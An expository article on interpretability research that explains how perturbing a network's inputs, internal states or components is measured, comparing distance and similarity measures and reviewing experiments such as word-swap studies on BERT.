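# Measuring how far a neural network's internal representations move when it is perturbed

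## What is perturbed, what is measured, and what is not predicted

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The lists passed between layers are the network's internal representations, and interpretability research tries to work out what they contain and how the network computes with them.

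A common experiment in this field is to change something in a network, hold everything else fixed, and measure how far the internal representations move. The design comes from neuroscience, where researchers record the activity of a population of neurons while changing a stimulus in a controlled way. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) explicitly adopted it in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, swapping words in sentences and comparing a language model's representations before and after. The experiment requires only a network whose internals can be inspected, and it always produces a number, but researchers often haven't predicted what that number should be.

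### Internal states and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an initial vector, its embedding. Every layer then contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Heads and feed-forward networks alike take the current vector at a position as input and add their result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, a sum that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, writes out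 component by component. In condensed form:

hₙ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here h₀ is the initial vector, and each u is the total that one layer's attention heads and feed-forward network contributed at that position.

An internal state, also called a "hidden state", "activation" or "representation", is the vector at a given layer and token position for a given input. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change made early can still be present many layers later. They also note that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same network. For this reason, displacement studies usually compare whole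 vectors instead of single coordinates.

### Two runs and a difference

Take an invented example. A language model with 24 layers processes the sentence "The shop is now open", and a researcher saves the internal state at layer 12 at the position of the last word, "open". This is the clean run. The researcher then replaces "now" with "not", runs the model again and saves the state at the same layer and position. This is the perturbed run. The displacement is the difference between the two saved vectors:

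δ = h(perturbed) − h(clean)

The displacement δ has as many entries as the state. Most studies reduce it to a single number, usually its length or the angle between the original and perturbed states. We take the length here to be 8 units.

The researcher measures the displacement at layer 12, called the read-off layer. This layer can be far from the perturbation, and the choice of layer affects the result. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position is the same in both runs, because the word there is "open" both times. It starts to differ only once attention heads have carried information over from the replaced word. At the positions of "The", "shop" and "is", the displacement stays at exactly zero through all 24 layers, because attention heads in a model of this kind use information only from the current and earlier positions. Unlike these zeros, the displacement of 8 units does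 not follow from the architecture.

Quite different research programmes use the same subtraction. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) subtracts the state for an original question from the states for reworded and altered versions of it. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) expresses the effect of a changed input at any layer as the perturbed activation minus the original one.

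### Three places to perturb

The shop example perturbs the input, as researchers do when they replace or shuffle words, or shift and crop an image. This method is easy to apply, but the change must pass through every layer before the read-off layer, so it can only produce internal states that some input leads to. Ren and colleagues argue that the states small changes can produce make up a highly constrained part of the space.

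A researcher can also leave the input alone and edit an internal state directly. Ren and colleagues do this by adding random noise after each layer's activation while the input and weights stay fixed. Activation patching is more targeted, replacing an internal state in one run with a state saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which uses two similar prompts that differ in some key respect. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the output changes. In the shop example, the researcher would save the layer-12 state at the last position of the "not" sentence and put it in at the same layer and position when running the "now" sentence. This amounts to adding δ to the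 clean state before layers 13 to 24 run.

The pair of prompts determines what such an experiment tests. If the sentence under study is "The Colosseum is in", a state from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where the model handles the landmark, while a state from an Italian version of the sentence helps locate where it stores the language of the prompt. The experiment does not detect components that treat both prompts alike.

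The direction of the replacement also matters. Putting clean states into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which states are sufficient to restore the original behaviour; the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents this version as the standard workflow. Putting corrupted states into a clean run (noising) shows which states the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs two components to both be right, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If one working component is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it. Zero ablation, which overwrites a state with zeros, and mean ablation, which overwrites it with an average over a dataset, need no second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found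 that variations in metric and method could lead to different interpretability results.

The remaining place to intervene is one component's contribution. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove a single term, or part of one, and leave the others unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) does this for single words with a method called Value Zeroing. At one layer, it sets to zero the vector through which a chosen word passes content to other positions, and compares the layer's output with and without that content. Applied to the shop sentence, it would measure how much "now" contributes to the state at "open" in a particular layer, with "now" still in the prompt. Deleting the word from the layer's input would also change the attention weights, so the measurement would combine the two effects.

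Researchers sometimes perturb a network's weights instead. Ren and colleagues point out that this changes the network being studied, whereas the other three kinds of perturbation leave it as trained.

### What a model of expected behaviour would supply

The researcher with the shop sentence now has a displacement of 8 units and has to interpret it. A model of expected behaviour would help. This is a statement, written before the experiment, of what the perturbation should do to the internal states or the output. It has three parts, and a researcher can have one of them without the others.

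The size of displacement to expect by chance is hard to state in raw units, because the length of the states varies so much between networks. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that residual-stream norms differ widely between model families, with StarCoder and Pythia the highest and OpenLLaMA the lowest, and it scales its injected noise to the norm of the residual stream. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. When they overlaid text on the image, the final-layer state in one small model moved by more than 1,000 units on average, but the cosine similarity between the old and new states was 0.866, which corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees. Two vectors of equal length at that angle are about half a length apart, so the states must have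 been roughly 2,000 units long or longer. A displacement of 8 units would be less than half a percent of the state's length in that network, but most of the length in a network whose states are 10 units long.

Even after dividing by the length of the state, the researcher needs a baseline, which can be either the displacement that a comparison perturbation produces or the distance between the states for unrelated inputs. If the states for two unrelated sentences are typically 9 units apart at layer 12, then changing "now" to "not" moved the state almost as far as changing the whole sentence would have. The same displacement would be small if those states were typically 80 units apart.

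The expectation also includes content, meaning the direction in which the state should move, which the length of δ does not measure. Suppose that replacing "shop" with "store" also moves the state by 8 units, but at right angles to the displacement that "not" produced. The two perturbed states are then about 11.3 units apart, further than either is from the clean state, but a table of lengths would give both the same value.

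Work on negation gives an example of an expectation about content. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". A model might suppress the words associated with Y, or it might construct a representation of "not Y" that promotes alternatives, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. In the shop sentence, suppression would weaken whatever "open" promotes, while construction would also add something like "closed". A displacement of 8 units is compatible with either. Zhou and colleagues used a series of causal and observational tests on two models to distinguish the mechanisms, and concluded that both operate, with construction the more prominent.

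The expectation should also cover whether the state should change at all. Replacing "shop" with "store" hardly changes what a sentence means, so whatever carries the meaning should arguably stay the same. Replacing "now" with "not" reverses the meaning, so it would be surprising if the state did not move. Dasgupta and colleagues explicitly require states for paraphrases to lie within a small distance of each other and states for inputs with different meanings to lie apart. One of their original questions is "What is the official language of France?" The meaning-bearing state should stay where it is when the question is reworded to ask which language holds official status in France, but it should move when the question asks for the national currency instead.

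Even a paraphrase should be expected to move the state as a whole because, as Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) note in *Invariant Atoms*, the same vector encodes wording, syntax, style and context along with meaning. The expectation of no change can apply only to part of the state, which must first be identified. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated that part by looking for directions that vary a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does. They then replaced that part of one prompt's state with the corresponding part from another prompt and measured the shift in next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing shifts. Across nine models, the shift was between 0.034 and 0.052 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, and between 0.337 and 0.427 when it came from a prompt in the same group with a different meaning. Exchanging the rest of the state, which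 should have held only wording, also shifted the output noticeably, so the separation was incomplete.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the internal state should have stayed the same, because the state can change as it should without changing the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation. The models favored the correct answer to the negated prompt just 45 to 58% of the time, yet in at least 95% of pairs the negation shifted the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction. The models were responding to "not", but attention in later layers then pushed the wrong answer back up.

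### Four questions about 8 units

Without a model of expected behaviour, the researcher is left with four questions. The simplest is whether the displacement is large, and the answer depends on the baseline.

The displacement δ does not necessarily reveal the network's own features. A feature direction is a direction in the space of internal states thought to stand for one concept the network computes with. Ahtesham and Zhong warn that directions of large variation need not correspond to meaningful factors, so if δ points mostly one way, that may not be the model's direction for "closed", or for negation. They add that even correctly identifying a region of semantic change does not determine its axes, because infinitely many rotated sets of directions span the same region.

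Whether the network would ever reach the perturbed state on its own depends on where the researcher intervened. "The shop is not open" is an ordinary sentence, so its layer-12 state belongs to the natural distribution, the set of states the network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Adding a random vector of length 8 to the clean state may produce a state outside that distribution. In patching, the inserted state is natural for the "not" sentence, but the states around it come from the "now" sentence, and perhaps no prompt produces that combination. Heimersheim and Nanda consider patching between prompts less likely than ablation to take a model far outside its usual range. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* offers tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt do take the model outside that range, and suggests that this may make the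 resulting claims unreliable.

The last question is whether the network uses the part that moved. Later layers read the residual stream through linear projections, so any component of δ that those projections discard has no effect on them. Wani and colleagues often found that the answer stayed the same when the internal state moved substantially. Later layers may have ignored much of the movement, or they may have used it but the effect was too weak to change the answer. Patching can help show whether the movement matters. If the researcher inserts the "not" state into the "now" run and the model continues as though the shop were closed, then something in those 8 units affects the later layers, although this doesn't show whether 8 units is a large movement.

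## Measuring the distance between two internal states

The 8 units in the shop example are a Euclidean distance, which is only one way to measure how far a state has moved. Other measures can rank two perturbations in the opposite order. For example, suppose the clean state is h = (10, 0), one perturbation moves it to a = (15, 0), and another moves it to b = (9.6, 2.8).

### Lengths and angles

Euclidean distance, also called L2 distance, is the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates:

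‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

By this measure a is 5 units from h and b is 2.83 units from h, so the first perturbation looks larger. L2 distance stays the same if we rotate the whole space or add one fixed vector to every state, but it grows tenfold if we multiply every state by ten. Dividing by the length of the clean state removes this dependence on scale. The resulting relative displacement, ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖, is 0.50 for a and 0.28 for b.

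The angle θ between the old and new states depends only on their directions:

cos θ = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

State a points in the same direction as h, so the angle between them is 0. State b has the same length as h but is turned 16.3 degrees away from it. Measured by angle, the second perturbation is therefore larger. Many papers report the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, which is 0.04 for b. For small angles, cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so it can make a moderate turn look negligible. The 30-degree turn that Wani and colleagues measured has a cosine distance of only 0.13.

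Angles also depend on where the origin is. If every state had an extra 100 units along the first coordinate, h would be (110, 0) and b would be (109.6, 2.8). They would still be 2.83 units apart, but the angle between them would fall to 1.5 degrees. A large component shared by all the states makes the angles between them small.

Another option is to standardise δ by dividing each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation over a dataset before taking the length. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.7. The standardised displacement is then 1.0 for a and 4.0 for b, because b moved along a coordinate that varies little. This measure depends on the choice of axes, which is a drawback for a transformer's residual stream, whose axes have no special status. If we rotate the axes in this example by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have a standard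 deviation of 3.57, and the displacements become 1.4 for a and 0.8 for b.

### Rescaling one coordinate

Suppose the next layer contains a neuron that adds 0.3 times the first coordinate to 0.5 times the second. It computes 3.0 for h, 4.5 for a and 4.28 for b. Suppose we then change the weights that produce the second coordinate so that it is 10 times larger for every input, and divide the neuron's weight on that coordinate by 10, from 0.5 to 0.05. The neuron still computes the same three values, and everything after it is unchanged too. But b is now (9.6, 28), which is 28.0 units from h, while a is still 5 units away. The L2 ranking has reversed, although the network computes the same function.

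| Measure | a | b | b after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 5.00 | 2.83 | 28.0 |
| L2 relative to ‖h‖ | 0.50 | 0.28 | 2.80 |
| Angle | 0° | 16.3° | 71.1° |
| Standardised distance | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The values for a do not change, because its second coordinate is zero. Standardising cancels the rescaling, because the standard deviation of the second coordinate also grows tenfold.

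*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of the argument. If a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, we can replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, without changing the layer's output. On this view, the scale of a direction in activation space seems to be an arbitrary result of how the network stores its numbers.

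Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless argue against discarding scale. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, is sensitive to scale and learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, so Euclidean distances between examples are similar across these networks. Training may therefore give a direction a consistent scale even though the network's function does not determine it.

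### What normalisation rules out

The rescaling trick does not work in a transformer's residual stream. Before each block (a set of attention heads or a feed-forward network), a normalisation layer adjusts the vector. The simplest version, RMSNorm, in effect divides the vector by its length. After the rescaling, h and a still have lengths 10 and 15, but the length of b rises from 10 to 29.6, so RMSNorm would divide h by the same number as before and b by a number almost three times as large. Undoing this would take a different correction for each input, which a fixed weight matrix cannot provide.

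Rotations don't have this problem, because they preserve length. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm gives an equivalent network if the weights change to match. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Multiplying the embedding matrix by Q rotates every initial state. RMSNorm divides each rotated state by the same length as before, so its output is the original output, rotated. Multiplying each block's input weights by the transpose of Q undoes the rotation, so the block's nonlinear step works on the same numbers as in the original network. Multiplying the block's output weights by Q then rotates the result to match the stream. After the last block, the output matrix removes the rotation. *ARO* (2026), which studies how to train large models, stresses that the embeddings,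 all layers and the output matrix must share one rotation, because everything adds into the same stream.

Ashkboos and colleagues used the theorem to shrink models by rotating the states onto their principal components and deleting the smallest components. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for.

Many older transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this step singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the model's function. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity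 for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion to align separate models.

The stream can also be rescaled without changing the function. Multiplying the embeddings and every block's output by ten makes the stream ten times longer, and the normalisers divide the factor out again. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that the factor can even differ from layer to layer, although the rewritten network then needs an extra multiplier on the residual path and no longer has a standard architecture. A displacement of 8 at layer 12 is therefore not in the same unit as a displacement of 8 at layer 20. But none of these rewritings changes angles or relative displacements, or reverses the L2 ranking of a and b within a single layer.

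This protection covers the residual stream but not the vectors inside a block. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) states that normalisation, biases and nonlinearities rule out arbitrary changes of basis in the stream, while exact continuous symmetries survive inside attention heads. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes these symmetries as any invertible linear change to the space that holds the content a head passes on, with a similar freedom in the space where the head computes its attention weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows, for example, that multiplying a head's value weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant leaves the head's contribution to the stream unchanged. In the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models, each neuron can be rescaled in the same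 way. The rescaling problem therefore applies in full to displacements measured inside a head or a feed-forward layer.

### Why equal distances can have unequal effects

Because the distance between two states is invariant under rotation, equivalent versions of a transformer give the same distance, but the network may still respond differently to equal distances. RMSNorm maps both h and a to (1, 0), so the next block receives the same input and returns the same output for each, even though they are 5 units apart. It maps b, which is only 2.83 units from h, to (0.96, 0.28), so the block receives a different input and can return a different output.

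The extra length of a can still matter later. If the block adds (0, 5) to the stream, the clean state becomes (10, 5), at 26.6 degrees to the first axis, and the perturbed state becomes (15, 5), at 18.4 degrees, so the next normaliser no longer maps them to the same vector.

Adding 1 to every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream moves the state by a Euclidean distance of 64. If LayerNorm is applied to the stream before every later block and before the output matrix, the output stays the same because LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the shift.

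### Small perturbations: the Jacobian and Fisher information

To include the network's response in the measurement, let f be the function that takes a state h to a later state or to the output. The Jacobian J is the matrix of its partial derivatives at h, and each entry gives how fast one output coordinate changes as one input coordinate changes. For a small step of size ε in a direction e of length 1,

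f(h + εe) ≈ f(h) + εJe

The length ‖Je‖ is the sensitivity in direction e. A displacement of the same size can have a large downstream effect in one direction and almost none in another.

For the neuron in the rescaling example, J is its two weights, (0.3, 0.5). The move to a changes the neuron's value by 1.5, and the move to b changes it by 1.28. After the rescaling, J becomes (0.3, 0.05) and the second displacement becomes (−0.4, 28), but their product is still 1.28 because the smaller weight cancels the larger displacement. For another neuron with weights (0.1, 0.5), the changes would be 0.5 and 1.36, which reverses the ranking. So even after accounting for the response, the ranking depends on how the later computation uses the state. The formula is exact for these neurons because they are linear. In a real network, J changes from one state to the next, and the approximation fails for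 large displacements.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, apply the same idea to the input. They treat a network's representation r of an image s as a noisy response with probability p(r|s), and ask how well an ideal observer could detect a small change to the image from the response alone. The Fisher information matrix measures this:

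I(s) = E[∇ log p(r|s) ∇ log p(r|s)ᵀ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, and E is the average over responses. The sensitivity to a small change e is √(eᵀ I(s) e). They study deterministic networks, so they assume Gaussian noise of equal size in every coordinate of the representation. The matrix then reduces to JᵀJ, and the sensitivity to ‖Je‖.

The equal-noise assumption treats one unit of movement in any coordinate of the read-off layer as equally detectable, so rescaling a coordinate there still changes the result. This problem doesn't arise if r is the next word a language model produces, because the model itself provides the probabilities. In that case, ½ eᵀ I e approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a small change e.

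The eigenvectors of I(s) with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the image changes to which a model is most and least sensitive. To compare several models, Feather and colleagues search for two image changes, called principal distortions, for which the ratio of a model's sensitivities varies most across models. The ratio removes each model's overall scale. In four nested models of early vision, random pairs of changes gave similar ratios across models, while the principal distortions separated the models clearly.

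*Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 26 layers from variants of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50. The distortions separated the variants by architecture when they had trained on either ordinary or stylised images, but by training method when some had instead trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. Measures based on widely spaced images can miss these differences, which concern tiny changes around one image.

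### Comparing many states at once

Most similarity measures for neural networks use widely spaced inputs. A researcher puts the states for n inputs in the rows of a matrix X and a second set of states for the same inputs in the rows of Y, subtracts each column's mean, and computes one score from the two matrices. The two sets often come from different layers or networks, but Y can also hold the same network's states after perturbation. Three families of measures are common.

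Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a pair of directions, one in each space, whose projections correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, so the rescaling example would not affect it. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that when the states have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any measure with this invariance gives the same score to all representations of full rank.

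They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in X with the pattern in Y, and equals 1 when they match. Rotating all the states or multiplying them by one constant has no effect on it, but stretching a single coordinate does.

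The orthogonal Procrustes distance between X and Y is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. It includes differences in scale unless the researcher normalises both matrices first.

These invariances are useful for comparing different networks, whose axes need not match, but they can hide the effect of a perturbation within a single network. If a perturbation adds the same vector to every state, subtracting the column means removes it, and all three measures show no change. They also show no change if the perturbation rotates every state by 90 degrees, even though the later weights are not rotated and would process the rotated states incorrectly. Rotation is harmless in the theorem of Ashkboos and colleagues only because the weights are rotated too.

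### Tests of the similarity measures

By 2021 these measures gave conflicting results on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting point learn similar representations. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed judging the measures by whether they respond to changes that affect a network's function and not to other changes.

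The experiments mainly used BERT, an early transformer language model. One test compared every layer of one network with every layer of a second that differed only in its random seed. PWCCA measured a larger distance between the two networks' versions of layer 7 than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network, so changing the seed affected it more than even a large difference in depth. CKA did better, and Procrustes fell between the two.

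The other test took a single layer and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. Ding and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the sentiment of a sentence from what was left. They counted a distance as detectable once it exceeded the distance between networks with different seeds. In the last layer, CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Procrustes reached it with about 85% of the components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%. They concluded that CKA missed changes in all but the top 10 principal components. This is because CKA uses squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate the score.

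They then checked how well each measure's distances tracked differences in function across larger collections of networks. When components were deleted, the rank correlation between distance and the loss of probe accuracy was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. Procrustes was the most consistent across tests. All three tracked accuracy on unusual inputs poorly when the networks differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for test sentences built around antonyms, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for sentences involving numbers.

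Later work showed that CKA can also respond strongly when almost nothing relevant has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two identical sets of states, moved part of one set in a fixed direction, and derived the value that CKA approaches as the distance moved grows. In a large dataset, moving a single state far enough makes the score collapse, because the limit contains a factor of roughly one over the number of states. Yet the network's computation does not change if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to push CKA values up or down while the networks' behaviour stayed nearly the same.

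High similarity scores can also mislead. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, optimised data directly for similarity to neural recordings and found that a high score did not guarantee that the data encoded task-relevant information as the recordings did. This was especially true of CKA. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra objective that changed how the neurons were organised. CKA and Procrustes scores stayed statistically the same, even though the two populations of neurons differed significantly in which inputs drove them. Standard CKA can also be high by chance, since it approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as features come to outnumber inputs, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment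 Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

### When function and representation come apart

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) develops the rescaling argument into a full account of two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden state is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible Q. The rescaling example is the case where Q multiplies the second coordinate by 10.

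They derived equations for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task optimally, and proved that the hidden states can take almost any arrangement. In one solution, the hidden states for a set of items trace the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the network's function but leaves the hidden states identical.

Robustness to noise removes some of this freedom if the noise is in the weights, but not if it is in the inputs. With input noise, the expected error depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, so it doesn't constrain how the network divides the computation between its layers. With weight noise, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden states and of the readout weights W₂. The solutions that minimise it differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden states, so the training data determine the lengths of the hidden states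 and the angles between them.

The rescaling example shows why. An error of 0.01 in the weight on the second coordinate changes the neuron's value for b by 0.028 before the rescaling and by 0.28 afterwards, because the coordinate is ten times larger. Shrinking the coordinate instead would require a large readout weight, which would amplify errors in the previous layer.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. They also rewrote trained networks in ways that preserve the function exactly, for example by rescaling or duplicating neurons. Noise in the weights damaged these versions faster than the originals. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small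 weights may push networks towards the constrained solutions, but they describe this as a bias of training and not a general principle.

Their result concerns comparisons between networks. A displacement experiment compares two runs of one network with the same weights, so the theorem does not make the 8 units in the shop example meaningless. It does mean that another network that computes the same function could show a very different displacement for the same change of word. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, add that symmetries in the inputs can also make representations functionally equivalent even though their similarity matrices differ.

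A survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, concludes that measures of representational and functional similarity cannot generally be expected to correlate. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give conditions under which representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity. They fix a family of allowed maps, such as rotations or all linear maps with an offset. Two representations are similar relative to that family if an allowed map can reconstruct each from the other, and functionally similar for a task if each contains the same usable information about the answer. When the reconstruction is lossless and combining two allowed maps always gives another allowed map, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task that the input determines.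 The converse fails because two representations can contain the same usable information for a task and differ in everything else.

Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers. They trained a map from one layer to another and measured how much of its accuracy the receiving network kept. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much.

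The guarantee does not apply directly to a perturbed network, because it relies on a trained map that translates one representation into the other. A perturbation experiment has no such map. The later layers apply their original weights to the new state, and may fail to use information that is still there in another form.

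## Perturbing the input or one word's contribution

Replacing "now" with "not" in the shop sentence leaves every other word in place, so a researcher can compare the two runs position by position. The effect of moving a word is harder to measure because a different word then occupies its old position, and subtracting the states there would mostly compare two unrelated words. Alleman and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2021, when they reordered words to study how BERT represents grammatical structure. BERT attends to words on both sides of each position, so a change anywhere in a sentence can move the state at every position.

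### Shuffling words and swapping phrases

Their sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a parse tree for each sentence. The tree groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases.

In the first experiment, Alleman and colleagues cut each sentence into chunks of n words (n-grams), with n between 1 and 7, and shuffled the chunks. With chunks of four words, one sentence became "in Detroit The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook". Words keep their order within each chunk, so a layer that uses only a few neighbouring words should respond strongly when single words are shuffled but weakly when chunks of seven are.

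They then exchanged two whole phrases within a sentence. As a control, they exchanged two spans that had the same number of words as the phrases but cut across phrase boundaries.

Finally, Alleman and colleagues swapped pairs of adjacent words. Each swap changes the word order equally little, but some swaps disrupt the tree more than others. They call the number of steps between the two words in the tree the syntactic distance. Two neighbours with the same parent are 2 steps apart, and each further step means that the swap breaks one more phrase boundary.

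### A distance with a reference point

For a sentence of T words, the states at one layer form a matrix with T rows and d columns, where d is the number of coordinates in a state. Alleman and colleagues standardised each coordinate, using its mean and standard deviation over the whole Treebank. This gives a matrix Z for the original sentence and Z̃ for the perturbed one. They then undid the permutation P that had reordered the words, so that each word's new state returned to the same row as its old one. The distortion is

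D = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

where the norm is the same as in the CKA formula (the Frobenius norm). Dividing by √(Td) makes long and short sentences comparable, as well as networks of different widths.

This measure has a natural reference point at √2, or about 1.41. A standardised coordinate has a variance of 1, so the difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2. Over all Td coordinates, the expected squared distance is 2Td, and dividing its square root by √(Td) gives √2. A distortion close to √2 therefore means that the perturbed states are about as far from the originals as independent draws would be.

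Shuffling a sentence is unlikely to move its states as far as √2, because the words are the same as in the original. A state that still encodes which word it belongs to will usually move less than √2, even if the network has lost all information about word order.

Alleman and colleagues also ran the experiments on untrained networks with random weights. Attention mixes words in these networks too, so a swap still moves their states. The distortion stayed flat across layers rather than accumulating with depth, and it was the same for every type of perturbation. The architecture alone therefore does not explain the patterns in trained networks.

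### What BERT's layers responded to

In trained BERT, shuffling small chunks distorted the states from the early layers onwards, while shuffling large chunks had little effect until the deeper layers. Alleman and colleagues concluded that deeper layers build their representations from longer stretches of text.

Swapping whole phrases caused less distortion than swapping spans that cut across phrases, even in the representations of words that had not moved. Swapping verb phrases caused more distortion than swapping noun phrases. Verb phrases are usually longer, but a strong difference remained in the middle layers after correcting for length. Swapping adjacent words caused more distortion when the syntactic distance between them was greater, and this effect became stronger in later layers.

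Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often, so BERT might respond to familiar word pairs rather than to phrases. To check this, Alleman and colleagues controlled for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. From layer 2 onwards, the control reduced the link between distortion and broken phrase boundaries by roughly 20 to 35%, but the link remained highly significant. In the embeddings and layer 1, the link was no longer distinguishable from zero.

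Changes in attention explained part of the effect. When the researchers controlled for how much each swap changed the attention weights, the correlation between distortion and syntactic distance fell substantially but did not disappear. They found similar patterns when they repeated the main experiments with other distance measures, and when they repeated the adjacent-word swaps with four related models.

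They predicted only that breaking a phrase would distort the states more than keeping it whole, and that breaking more boundaries would distort them more still. Because this prediction could have failed, testing it is more informative than measuring a displacement with no prediction. But they did not predict the size or direction of the displacement, and the same order can have other explanations. For example, the control for word pairs covers the two words that change places but not their new neighbours. A swap across a phrase boundary may distort the states more because it produces a stranger sentence.

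Alleman and colleagues found some evidence of what had changed by training linear probes on the original sentences and applying them to the perturbed states. Distortion was consistently related to how much worse the probes became at reconstructing distances in the parse tree, but only weakly related to how much worse they became at predicting parts of speech. The states had therefore lost some syntactic information that a probe could read, but this does not establish that BERT uses that information.

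### Later evidence on phrases

Later work partly supports the idea that context widens with depth. *LIG* (2026) traces how much each word contributes to every other word's state from one layer to the next. In its worked example, contributions in the layers near the input come mostly from neighbouring words. By the middle layers, the distant phrase "a decline of 19%" contributes increasingly to the states of the words in "The firm's drop in net". The example is only one sentence, though, and the method differs from shuffling.

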